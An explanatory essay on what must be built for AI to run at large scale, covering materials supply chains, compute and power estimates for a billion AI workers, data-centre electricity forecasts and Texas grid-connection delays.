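# What must be built before AI can run at large scale: power, data centres, heavy industry and the first factories in space

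## The chain from mine to working AI

Artificial intelligence runs on machines that a long chain of industries builds and powers. Mines supply ore and quartz. Refineries turn these into metal and pure silicon, and chip factories, known as fabs, turn the silicon into processors. The processors sit in data centres, which get their electricity from power plants through the grid. Economists and AI researchers study this chain because it may determine how quickly AI can change anything outside a computer.

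Suppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, existed tomorrow as a finished program. What would people still have to build before it could do much of the world's work, and how long would that take? Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, considers almost exactly this case in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He expects such a program to be able to do office work and run machinery, but grants that the factories and machines needed to automate production do not yet exist.

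### From ore to robots

Silicon begins as quartzite, a common rock, which smelters reduce to silicon metal. In the United States, most of this metal goes to makers of aluminium alloys and silicones. Refiners purify some of it into polysilicon, the grade that chips and solar panels require. In *Silicon*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, Schnebele (2026) judges resources adequate for many decades in most producing countries, although China made almost 80% of the world's silicon materials in 2025. Reaching the required purity is harder than finding the rock. One American plant gave up on polysilicon after it failed to reach the quality and volume its customer wanted.

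The chip industry also needs a much rarer, high-purity quartz, which manufacturers fuse into crucibles. They melt polysilicon in the crucibles to form ingots, then slice the ingots into thin discs called wafers. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, reports that two companies around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, produce this quartz in the United States, that few other places have it, and that most uses have no economic substitute. Quartz crystal grown in factories, called cultured crystal, could replace the mined kind, but in 2025 it cost about $200 a kilogram, while mined high-purity quartz cost at most $12. Supply is also limited. The United States imported about 70 tonnes of cultured crystal that year, while its high-purity quartz producers sold roughly 100,000 tonnes.

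Nearly every later stage uses copper, aluminium and steel. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* traces some of the links: steel needs iron ore, coal and electricity, machinery needs steel, electronics and plastics, and a factory needs concrete, steel and machinery. "Chain" is a simplification, because steelworks need power plants, which themselves need steel.

Fabs print circuits on wafers. A packaging plant then encloses each piece of silicon in a casing that brings in power and carries off heat. The important products for AI are accelerator chips, which perform very many calculations in parallel, and high-bandwidth memory, which keeps them supplied with data. Server makers assemble both into computers. Binder's reference machine has eight accelerators and draws about 12 kilowatts.

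A data centre produces computation by giving those servers a building, cooling, a network and steady current. The current comes from a power plant, over transmission lines and through transformers, which change the voltage. According to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), a rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could by 2027 draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

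The chain could stop there for work done on a screen. Physical work needs robots, or other machines that an AI can steer. Binder compares the parts of a humanoid robot (metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors) to those of a car. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, puts the number of humanoids produced so far below 100,000. If robots became good and numerous enough, they could also dig the ore and build the fabs. AI that kept the whole chain going without human labour would be what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient.

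How long construction takes depends on lead times, meaning the time from ordering equipment or starting a project to having it in service. The IEA gives lead times of two to three years for a transformer, about five for a gas turbine, about two for a new chip factory, and as much as five to ten for a grid connection in many jurisdictions. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives one to two years for most ordinary factories and cites Tesla's Shanghai plant, built in 168 days, as an example of best practice.

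A developer who orders everything on the same day waits only as long as the slowest item takes. The waits start to add up once suppliers run out of capacity, because a turbine maker with a full order book must first build a factory, and somebody must make the machine tools for that factory. Much of a five-year wait for a turbine is presumably time in a queue, which a manufacturer with more capacity could shorten. A first large wave of construction will still take years, though people disagree about how much abundant machine intelligence could shorten that time.

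### Power, energy and the size of the world's supply

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, so the energy it uses is its power multiplied by the time it runs. A 12-kilowatt server running for a year (8,760 hours) uses about 105,000 kilowatt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor, and one gigawatt sustained for a year is 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

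The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 GW. The required capacity is higher, because the grid must be able to meet peak demand and developers often reserve a larger connection than they use at first, while they fill the building with servers. A data centre reported as "one gigawatt" may draw well under that for a long time.

The world uses energy at a rate of roughly 18 to 20 terawatts (TW), which serves as a yardstick for everything larger. A terawatt is 1,000 GW. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts total supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules (EJ). An exajoule is a billion billion joules and a watt is one joule per second, so 600 EJ spread over the 31.5 million seconds in a year is 19 TW. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports a rise of 8 EJ, or 1.3%,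 which implies a total of about 620 EJ, or just under 20 TW. Both growth figures are rounded, so this second estimate is accurate only to within a terawatt or two.

Data centres use 55 GW, about 0.3% of that total. This comparison understates their share because the total includes all the fuel people burn, and about two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat, according to the Energy Institute's review. Their share of electricity alone was slightly more than 1.5%.

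### Doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase in each period is proportional to its present size. Robots that build robots would multiply this way, at least for a while, because twice as many robots could build twice as many new ones. At a continuous growth rate *g*, a stock of *N* robots grows to *N*e^(*gt*) after time *t* and doubles every (ln 2)/*g*, or about 0.69/*g*.

A hypothetical stock of 1,000 robots growing at a continuous 35% a year would double about every two years (0.69 / 0.35). It would reach 2,000 robots after two years, 4,000 after four and about 32,000 after ten. If a plant instead added a fixed 500 robots a year, the stock would also reach 2,000 after two years, but only 6,000 after ten.

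Official statistics usually give growth from one year to the next. For these figures, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Data-centre electricity use rose 17% in 2025. If that pace held, use would double in ln 2 / ln 1.17, or about 4.4 years.

### Bottlenecks that cap and bottlenecks that delay

"Bottleneck" can mean a limit on a quantity or a delay in its growth. The sunlight that reaches the Earth, for example, limits how much solar power anyone can collect here. But suppose a stock of robots doubles every two years, and a shortage sets it back by two years. If growth then resumes at the same rate, there will be half as many robots at every later date as there would have been without the shortage, but the stock will still reach any given size, two years late.

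The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI servers can be added each year. The IEA cites analysts who estimate that present production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. While that limit holds, total AI server capacity can keep growing, but at best linearly. Memory makers are building new factories, and the IEA expects the physical constraints on data centres to ease after 2030, so it treats the shortage as a delay rather than a permanent cap.

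It is less clear how to classify labour. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Jones (2026) describes production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest link limits output, so the large gains come only when machines can do the vast majority of the tasks. Binder replies, in effect, that the wait holds back growth less than it seems. If people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to the remaining one, and output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short again. The arithmetic is right, but the growth depends on those workers being able to learn the remaining task and being in a place where they can do it. A former accountant may not be much use as a specialist in chip-making equipment. Both Jones and Binder describe a delay, and they differ mainly over how much growth can happen before machines can do the last tasks.

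A similar disagreement appears in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. One reader thought that making the most advanced chips might well be the main obstacle to rapid growth. Binder answered that chip-making is a small share of all the physical capital, and that a larger chip sector can make up for long lead times. The reader replied that everything then depends on whether vastly greater spending can expand a very complex industry quickly. Current lead times can't settle this, because they come from a market where spending has never reached that scale.

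### Two explosions and their order

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a still better machine, which could do the same, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. The term now covers any rapid growth in AI capability that happens once AI does the research that improves AI.

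An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical output once machines can build more machines without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar describe a set of factories that make parts for machines, which make parts for other machines, until together they can reproduce the whole set, so no single robot would have to copy itself. The economists Trammell and Korinek distinguish automating production, which lets machines replicate themselves, from automating research, which lets machines improve themselves. Replication can make output grow very fast even without new inventions.

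Forethought's note argues that the industrial explosion would start after the intelligence explosion, because cognitive tasks are easier to automate. The tasks of AI research are less varied than those of physical industry. Documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings show how people do office work, whereas data on physical tasks are expensive to gather. Software work also avoids the difficulties of working with physical objects.

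Binder's essay gives some reason to doubt the point about data. He argues that an AI that could do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, and so could also operate a robot. If he is right, the gap in ability between desk work and physical work might close soon after AGI arrives. But factories would still have to build the robots, and this second cause of delay does not depend on how capable the software is.

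Davidson and Hadshar also expect the industrial explosion to run more slowly at first, for two reasons. One is that the underlying technology improves more slowly. By their figures, the computation a dollar of AI chips buys doubles about every two years, the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, and that of robot technology doubles perhaps every one to four years. The robot figure is a guess, and its range includes the figure for chips, so this reason depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve.

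Their other reason, the time each turn of the loop takes, is stronger. Once a company has trained a capable AI, it can run millions of copies at once, but even with a perfect design for a humanoid robot, manufacturing millions of them would take years. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the lags. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Introducing a better chip design in existing fabs and producing a stock of the new chips takes many months, and building new fabs takes years.

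That last item also shows that the two explosions overlap. Robots that build fabs add to industrial output, and the chips from those fabs add to AI capability, so an intelligence explosion that had used up the easy gains in software would depend on industry. Physical output could also rise before robots are available. Davidson and Hadshar describe an earlier stage in which AI systems monitor human workers through phone cameras and microphones and tell them how to work better. That could raise output considerably, and so could office workers moving to manual jobs once AI does their old ones. But both gains run out, because people can only work so efficiently and the supply of former office workers is finite.

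### Measurements and models

Nobody has observed either explosion, so the evidence on an automated economy differs in kind from the evidence on today's build-out, even where the numbers for both look precise. Figures for electricity use, mine output and lead times describe things that have happened, though they include some estimates. The IEA, for example, calls data on data centres patchy and models their electricity consumption from server shipments. Its figure of 950 TWh for 2030 is a projection based on assumptions about demand, efficiency and supply.

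Claims about a fully automated industry, such as that its output could double about every year, come from models. So do estimates of how many workers' tasks a given stock of chips could perform, how long AI could keep going without people, and how quickly factories in space could multiply. Such models often start from good measurements. Binder's uses official records of what each American industry buys from every other, then assumes that robots and computers have replaced all the workers, that the research needed for this is finished, and that production methods stay the same. He distinguishes between how fast growth could be starting from today's equipment and how fast it could be with today's technology and a stock of equipment chosen for growth. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought the analyses established that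 an industrial explosion is possible but gave very little indication of how likely it is.

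## How much computing and power a large AI workforce would need

To estimate the electricity an AI workforce would use, start with the number of workers and the computation each one needs. Divide by what one server can compute, then multiply by the power that server draws:

power = workers × computation per worker ÷ computation per server × power per server

Server power is easy to measure, and chip makers publish the speed of their chips, though servers rarely reach that speed. The computation needed per worker is much less certain, because nobody has built an AI that can do everything a human worker does. Researchers often use an estimate of the computation needed to match a human brain instead.

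### From synapses to operations per second

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. One petaFLOP per second (PFLOP/s) is 10^15 operations per second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) concluded that 1 PFLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts.

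Carlsmith put most weight on a count of the signals that pass between neurons, set out in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. A simple model of one signal's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the biology is more complicated. Multiplying these figures gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, or 0.01 to 100 PFLOP/s. He budgets separately for modelling when each neuron fires, and his 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron gives the same range for the whole brain. He thinks that learning probably fits within this range too, and that other signalling in the brain adds little because it tends to be slower,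 less precise or less common.

Other methods agree only loosely. One starts with the retina, whose function computers can partly reproduce, and scales up to the whole brain. An old estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec scales up to 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second, while recent neural-network models of the retina scale up to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith trusts the second range less, partly because those models may use far more computation than the task requires. Another method sets an upper limit using the brain's energy budget and the minimum energy physically needed to erase information. Considering all the evidence, he put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s to match the brain at less than 10%.

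Carlsmith compares the estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough, though fewer might do. Binder therefore calls the 1 PFLOP/s figure a loose upper bound. That is a stronger claim than Carlsmith's, which was only that the figure is more likely than not enough. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, also warned that the experts he reached may have favoured low estimates.

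### A billion workers

Binder combines Carlsmith's central figure with his 12-kilowatt reference server, which has eight Nvidia H100 accelerators. He puts the server's speed at 30 PFLOP/s with the low-precision 8-bit numbers that AI models can use. The hardware costs about $275,000, and a share of the building, cooling, power equipment and network brings the total to about $425,000.

A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, while a server can run for all of them. Replacing one worker therefore takes 1 PFLOP/s × 2,000 / 8,760, or 0.23 PFLOP/s on average, and one server does the work of about 130 people. Replacing a billion workers, well under half of the people who work today, would take about 7.6 million servers. These would draw 91 GW and cost $3.2 trillion.

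A constant demand of 91 GW uses 800 TWh a year, or 2.5% of the world's electricity. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, the requirement is 0.9 GW, and at the high end it is 9 TW, almost half the world's current rate of energy use from all sources. These averages also depend on the work being spread evenly over day and night. If every employer wanted AI workers during the same 2,000 hours of the year, operators would need more than four times as many servers.

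Physical work also requires robots. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot draws about 1 kW and works nearly around the clock, so that it replaces about four people. Replacing a billion manual workers would take about 230 million robots, which would draw 230 GW and cost almost $7 trillion at his assumed price of $30,000 each. The data-centre servers that run the AI steering them would draw another 91 GW, bringing the total to about 320 GW, or 9% of present electricity generation. On these assumptions, the robots use more power and cost more than the computing, and manufacturers today build only a tiny fraction of the number needed. But in a workforce of a billion, many would have desk jobs and need no body, and a driverless lorry may replace a driver more cheaply than a humanoid could.

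### Rated speed and achieved speed

Binder's 30 PFLOP/s is about double what eight H100s can do on most models. Nvidia's specification assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, so the research institute Epoch AI halves the figure in *Largest AI Data Center* (2026), to a peak of 1.979 PFLOP/s per chip. Eight chips then reach about 16 PFLOP/s.

Even this is a peak. While a model is answering users, its chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, the institute assumes that they achieve 5% to 30% of their rated speed. Carlsmith set the problem aside by supposing that memory and communication would always keep up, and he cautioned readers against drawing conclusions about particular computers from his figures. The correction is large:

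| Speed of an eight-chip server, for a billion workers at 1 PFLOP/s each | Servers | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 PFLOP/s, fully used (Binder) | 7.6 million | 91 GW | $3.2 trillion |
| 16 PFLOP/s, fully used | 14 million | 170 GW | $6 trillion |
| 16 PFLOP/s, 30% achieved | 48 million | 580 GW | $20 trillion |
| 16 PFLOP/s, 5% achieved | 290 million | 3.5 TW | $120 trillion |

The power figures in the last two rows are somewhat too high, because a chip waiting for data draws less power than a busy one. Even so, if Carlsmith's central figure is right, a billion AI workers on today's hardware would probably need at least several hundred gigawatts.

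### Counting from work done

AI systems already do some paid work, and the computation this takes may be a better starting point than the brain. Epoch AI used this approach for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. It estimated that the model generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. Epoch AI then made two estimates of how many tokens equal a day of human work.

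People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, GPT-5 would equal 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which would make it equal to only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two estimates, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, running on chips equivalent to 480,000 H100s, would equal 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million workers.

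At the same ratio, a billion workers would need about 69 million H100s. At Binder's 1.5 kW per chip, these would draw about 100 GW, with a confidence interval of roughly 2 GW to 1.8 TW. *Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, makes a cruder estimate from the prices of AI services, that one H100 can do an hour of expert labour in half an hour on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, a billion workers would need about 170 GW.

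The first of these results is very close to Binder's 91 GW, partly by luck, because two differences in the assumptions nearly cancel. Binder assumes far faster chips than Epoch AI does, but Epoch AI's figures imply that GPT-5 does an hour of work at about 0.05 PFLOP/s, a twentieth of Carlsmith's central estimate. The 0.05 PFLOP/s figure may be too low for whole jobs, since it covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, and the harder parts of a job might take much more computation per hour. Still, estimates from actual work seem a better guide than neuroscience as models take on more kinds of task, and they suggest that the workforce would need power in the low hundreds of gigawatts with 2025 technology.

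### Cheaper answers and longer tasks

Any estimate based on one year's technology soon goes out of date. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026) reports Emberson and Roodman's finding that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that the energy an AI system uses per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Two more years of tenfold falls would reduce Epoch AI's 100 GW to about 1 GW, for AI workers no better than GPT-5.

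People have used much of that saving to run harder tasks. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* (2026) gives about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical chatbot question. It also cites IEA estimates for agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps. A standard agent request uses an estimated 1.1 watt-hours and one with extended reasoning about 50, counting only the chips' electricity. Binder's assumptions allow 400 watt-hours for an hour of human-equivalent work, enough for about 1,300 chatbot questions or eight of the agent's extended-reasoning requests.

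Electricity use at data centres built for AI rose 50% in 2025, according to the IEA. If the energy needed for a given task fell tenfold that year, those centres did work equivalent to about 15 times as many tasks as in 2024, so demand grew faster than efficiency. It is uncertain whether that would continue once AI could do a whole job. Employers might settle for the cheapest model that is good enough, or keep paying for better ones.

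### What data centres use now

The world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up from about 415 TWh the year before. In April 2025 the IEA forecast that they would use 945 TWh in 2030, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *AI set to drive doubling of electricity demand from data centres*. After a year of heavy investment, the forecast has barely changed and is now 950 TWh, or around 3% of world electricity demand. In slides from June 2026 the IEA kept the same projection, explaining that shortages of energy equipment and chips limit how fast demand can rise before 2030.

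Most of this electricity is not used for AI. Our World in Data, using IEA figures, puts the electricity use of AI-focused data centres at 155 TWh in 2025 and forecasts 465 TWh in 2030, which are average draws of 18 GW and 53 GW. Binder's billion AI workers would need about five times the 2025 figure and 1.7 times the 2030 forecast.

The Energy Institute gives a much higher total for 2025, 788 TWh. It uses data from S&P Global, which includes cryptocurrency mining, and Our World in Data estimates that mining explains almost two-thirds of the gap. The rest probably comes from differences in method. S&P starts from the capacity of data centres and assumes how heavily operators use it, while the IEA tries to estimate consumption more directly.

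Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the main manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at full load. This is the chips' rated power multiplied by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and other equipment. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported an earlier Epoch AI count of just over 10 GW, roughly what the chips would draw without the other equipment. The 30 GW estimate is consistent with the IEA's lower figure of 18 GW, because chips seldom run at full load and many of those sold in 2025 worked for only part of the year.

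Epoch AI counts those sales as equal to 20.2 million H100s, which could run almost 300 million digital workers at the ratio it found for GPT-5. With Carlsmith's central figure and chips running at 5% to 30% of their rated speed, the number falls to between 9 and 50 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If AGI arrived as a finished program tomorrow, the existing chips could run a workforce the size of a large country's, at least for work that doesn't require a body.

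### The power to train

Those figures assume every chip is doing a worker's job, but AI companies also use chips to train models and run experiments. A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, found that AI's power demand split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. Our World in Data thinks serving users takes most of the power, since training Grok 4, a large xAI model, took only about 0.2% of AI's electricity in 2025. But a final training run is a poor measure of the computation needed to develop a model. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, notes that companies use many times as much on experiments and abandoned models.

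Training also matters because a single run needs so much power at once. By 2025 the largest runs drew more than 100 megawatts, and their power demand had been growing 2.2-fold a year. The computation in leading runs grew faster, at 4 to 5 times a year, but more efficient chips and longer runs offset part of the increase. Many runs now exceed 100 days, so companies have less room to lengthen them further. If computation grows 4.5-fold in a year, efficiency improves by 40% and runs lengthen by 15%, power must grow by 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or 2.8-fold. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, which would bring the largest runs to between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030.

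OpenAI's total computing capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, so a single 10 GW run would need about five times that much. Developers could spread such a run over several sites linked by fibre-optic cable.

Epoch AI and EPRI also judged that total AI capacity could plausibly pass 100 GW worldwide by 2030, assuming the United States keeps half of it. Ostrovsky's newer extrapolation has American AI data centres alone reaching 100 GW by the end of the decade. The IEA's 53 GW is average draw and the other figures are capacity, so the real gap is smaller, but Ostrovsky's figure is still well above the IEA's projection. Epoch AI and EPRI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the power. The IEA's lower projection seems better founded for the years to 2030, given how long it takes to get grid connections and turbines.

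### The case that forecasts run too high

The energy analyst Amory Lovins doubts that demand will grow as quickly as the industry claims. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a paper from his own firm, Lovins (2025) recalls the American coal industry's 1999 claim that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Investors paid for hundreds of power plants that nobody needed. He expects the same mistake again because the demand for AI services and the electricity each service needs are both very uncertain, and the uncertainties multiply.

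Lovins also objects to forecasters who treat a few places crowded with data centres as typical of a country. Data centres used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023, but total American grid electricity use fell that year and rose only 2% the next. He also doesn't accept requests for power as evidence of future use. By early 2025 the Texas grid operator had received requests for 99 GW from new users of all kinds, more than the state's record peak load. Lovins expects that developers will never build many of their proposed data centres.

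He estimated that data centres accounted for about 5% of the worldwide increase in electricity use in 2024, and he expected 5% to 10% a year until 2030. The data published since then support him. In 2025 data centres added about 70 TWh, while world generation rose by roughly 800 TWh on Our World in Data's rounded totals, so their share was a little under 10%.

Lovins did underestimate AI's share of data-centre electricity. He put it at 11% for 2025 in one passage and about a quarter in another, whereas the IEA's figures for AI-focused centres imply 32%. Some of that gap may come from definitions, because an AI-focused centre can do other work. The IEA also has a different reason for keeping its forecast level. It finds that scarce equipment is holding back an investment boom, while Lovins feared that customers would not appear. A glut could still follow if suppliers expand and AI revenue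 then disappoints.

Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, also complain that many assessments of AI lack rigour. They consider AI's effects on the rest of the economy much harder to analyse than the electricity that AI systems use directly. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. At today's level of demand that is 200 to 800 GW, possibly more than the servers themselves would draw. However, the IEA was modelling a modest boost to productivity, not a billion new workers.

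Lovins's warning concerns the AI that companies can sell now. It applies less to AI that could replace workers, because employers would have an obvious reason to pay for it. At the $70,000 a year that Binder assumes for a worker, a server that replaced 130 people would earn back its cost in about 17 days. At 16 PFLOP/s and 5% of rated speed, it would replace only three or four people but still pay for itself in under two years, before electricity and other running costs. A billion AI workers would push wages down and lengthen both periods, but at first the supply of servers and power would probably limit the workforce more than demand would.

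## Getting electricity to data centres

One data centre campus can now need as much electricity as a city. Stargate, which OpenAI and its partners are building at Abilene in Texas, should draw 1.2 GW at peak, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that it will take around two years to build and cost $32 billion, including the computers. Arranging a grid connection often takes longer than building the campus.

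### One gigawatt from request to delivery

A developer who wants a gigawatt first finds land, then applies to the local utility and the grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region. Engineers simulate the grid in its busiest hours with the new load added. If a line or transformer would overload, the utility estimates what an upgrade would cost, and the developer decides whether to go on. A further study determines how to make the physical connection and produces another bill. The utility starts to build only after these studies are done and the two sides have signed an agreement.

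When an applicant leaves the queue for a grid connection, engineers may have to redo the studies for projects further back. Those studies may have assumed, for example, that the applicant would pay for a new line, which now won't be built. Works in Progress describes a 242-megawatt wind project that was already running when a restudy raised its upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million. Many operators now study projects in groups so that one withdrawal has less effect.

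The best figures on waiting times are for power plants, which go through a separate but similar queue. These waits also affect data centres, because a grid without spare capacity needs new plants before it can serve new customers. The median time from request to signed agreement was well over three years in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual review, published in July 2026. Plants took more than five years to reach commercial operation. In 2005 the median plant waited less than 20 months for its connection. The backlog has begun to shrink, falling 10% in 2025 to 2,061 GW, and four large grid operators signed agreements for record amounts of capacity.

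A utility has little reason to order a large transformer before the study shows which one it needs, so the two to three years the IEA gives for a transformer may add to the years of study. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, gives two to five years for new gas plants and five to ten for nuclear plants or for transmission lines to distant wind and solar farms. The centre calls the energy transition misguided, but its ranking of these options by speed is not unusual. Its two-year figure for gas is well below the IEA's five years, presumably because it is for smaller turbines and engines.

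Developers can seek environmental permits while the grid study is under way. In Texas, one state agency handles permits for both air pollution and stormwater runoff from building sites.

| Step | Typical time | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Building a large AI data centre | around 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Grid connection, many jurisdictions | 5 to 10 years | IEA |
| Large transformer | 2 to 3 years | IEA |
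| Gas turbine | about 5 years | IEA |
| New power plant, request to signed agreement | well over 3 years | Berkeley Lab |
| New power plant, request to operation | over 5 years | Berkeley Lab |
| New nuclear plant or long transmission line | 5 to 10 years | National Center for Energy Analytics |

A finished grid connection is of little use if the region has too few power plants to meet peak demand. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, has forecast that it will not have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028. PJM, which runs the grid in a region stretching from Chicago to New Jersey, failed in 2025 to buy as much future capacity as it expected to need.

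### The Texas queue

By July 2026, large users had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to connect 474 GW of demand, while the record demand on its grid, set that month, was 91 GW. About 90% of the requests came from data centres, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). That is around 427 GW, up from 143.5 GW in October 2025. It is also four times the average draw that the IEA projects for all the world's data centres in 2030.

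Most of these projects will never be built, much as Lovins warned in 2025. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that a company only had to fill out an information form to get a place in the queue. A developer who wanted one campus could apply at several sites to see which had the cheapest connection, or apply before finding a customer. Long waits encourage such applications because they make an early place more valuable.

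Past applications to connect power plants give some idea of how many data centre requests will lead to finished projects. Of the generating capacity that developers applied to connect to American grids between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn. More than 40% of projects drop out even after signing a connection agreement. If the Texas requests were built at the same rate, they would add about 62 GW of demand. This is only a rough guide, because data centre projects fail for different reasons. But 62 GW is two-thirds of the state's record demand, so even a greatly inflated queue can contain more demand than the grid can serve.

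Texas has tried to separate the serious projects from the rest. Senate Bill 6, a state law of June 2025, covers users of 75 MW or more. Before ERCOT, the grid operator, will study a project, the applicant must show control of a site, make financial commitments and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. ERCOT planned to study the most advanced projects together in a group called Batch Zero. Most had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

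The deposit for a gigawatt is $50 million. The National Center for Energy Analytics estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $10 billion, plus $20 billion for the chips, so the deposit is less than 0.2% of the total. It did little to screen out projects. In June the energy data company Enverus expected 55 projects totalling 21.7 GW to qualify (Haubert, 2026, *ERCOT Large Load*). In August ERCOT (2026) counted about 205 GW as eligible, more than twice the state's record demand. The next screening is tentatively set for June 2027, when developers must post security for their projects and prove that they control their sites (ERCOT, 2026).

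On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the ERCOT queue and stopped approvals until the audit was finished. The order might not apply to projects outside ERCOT's region or those running entirely on their own generators, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). ERCOT had been due to tell utilities by 7 August how it would classify each project. It called that off the same day, in its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026), and sent out conditional classifications on 3 September, according to Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026).

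On 21 September Abbott also told the state environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. This threatened projects that the first order had spared, because a gas-fired plant needs an air permit whether or not it connects to the grid. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that some construction permits still went through, and that the agency suspended them and shut down its automated filing system after campaigners noticed.

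Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. On 16 November the environmental agency resumed normal reviews. The agency's first data centre permit after that appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026), which cites Politico.

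KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects in the audit had answered ERCOT's survey of more than 250 questions by 3 December, but only six of over 400 had agreed to let ERCOT publish their answers. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and take it to the state's regulators a week later. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January. A developer who was waiting for approval in August had therefore lost four months by early December and could face a second pause in the new year.

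### Generating power on site

Many developers would rather not wait for a grid connection, and Works in Progress reports that they are considering off-grid power for 62% of data centres. When xAI's Memphis data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines on site. Ostrovsky cites xAI's 140 MW data centre, which came online in 122 days, as proof that gas can supply power quickly.

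Casey Handmer, who runs a company that makes synthetic fuel with solar power, explains the appeal of gas turbines in *China is killing the US on energy*, an interview with Patel. Turbines arrive on lorries, and an ordinary gas pipeline carries far more energy than overhead power lines and is easier to upgrade. He recalls that the turbine's fast-moving hot parts cost about $35 per megawatt-hour, before fuel or cooling. For a steady gigawatt, that would be roughly $300 million a year.

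Turbine supply is the main limit. Handmer said in 2025 that buyers had already reserved every turbine that makers could deliver before about 2030, which fits the IEA's five-year wait. Utilities want the same turbines, and the gas capacity waiting to join American grids rose 86% in 2025, to 253 GW. On-site plants also pollute the air near homes. Nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in neighbourhoods around the Memphis site after the turbines were installed. Grid power is on average cheaper and more reliable, so xAI planned to keep its turbines only as a backup once the grid upgrades were complete.

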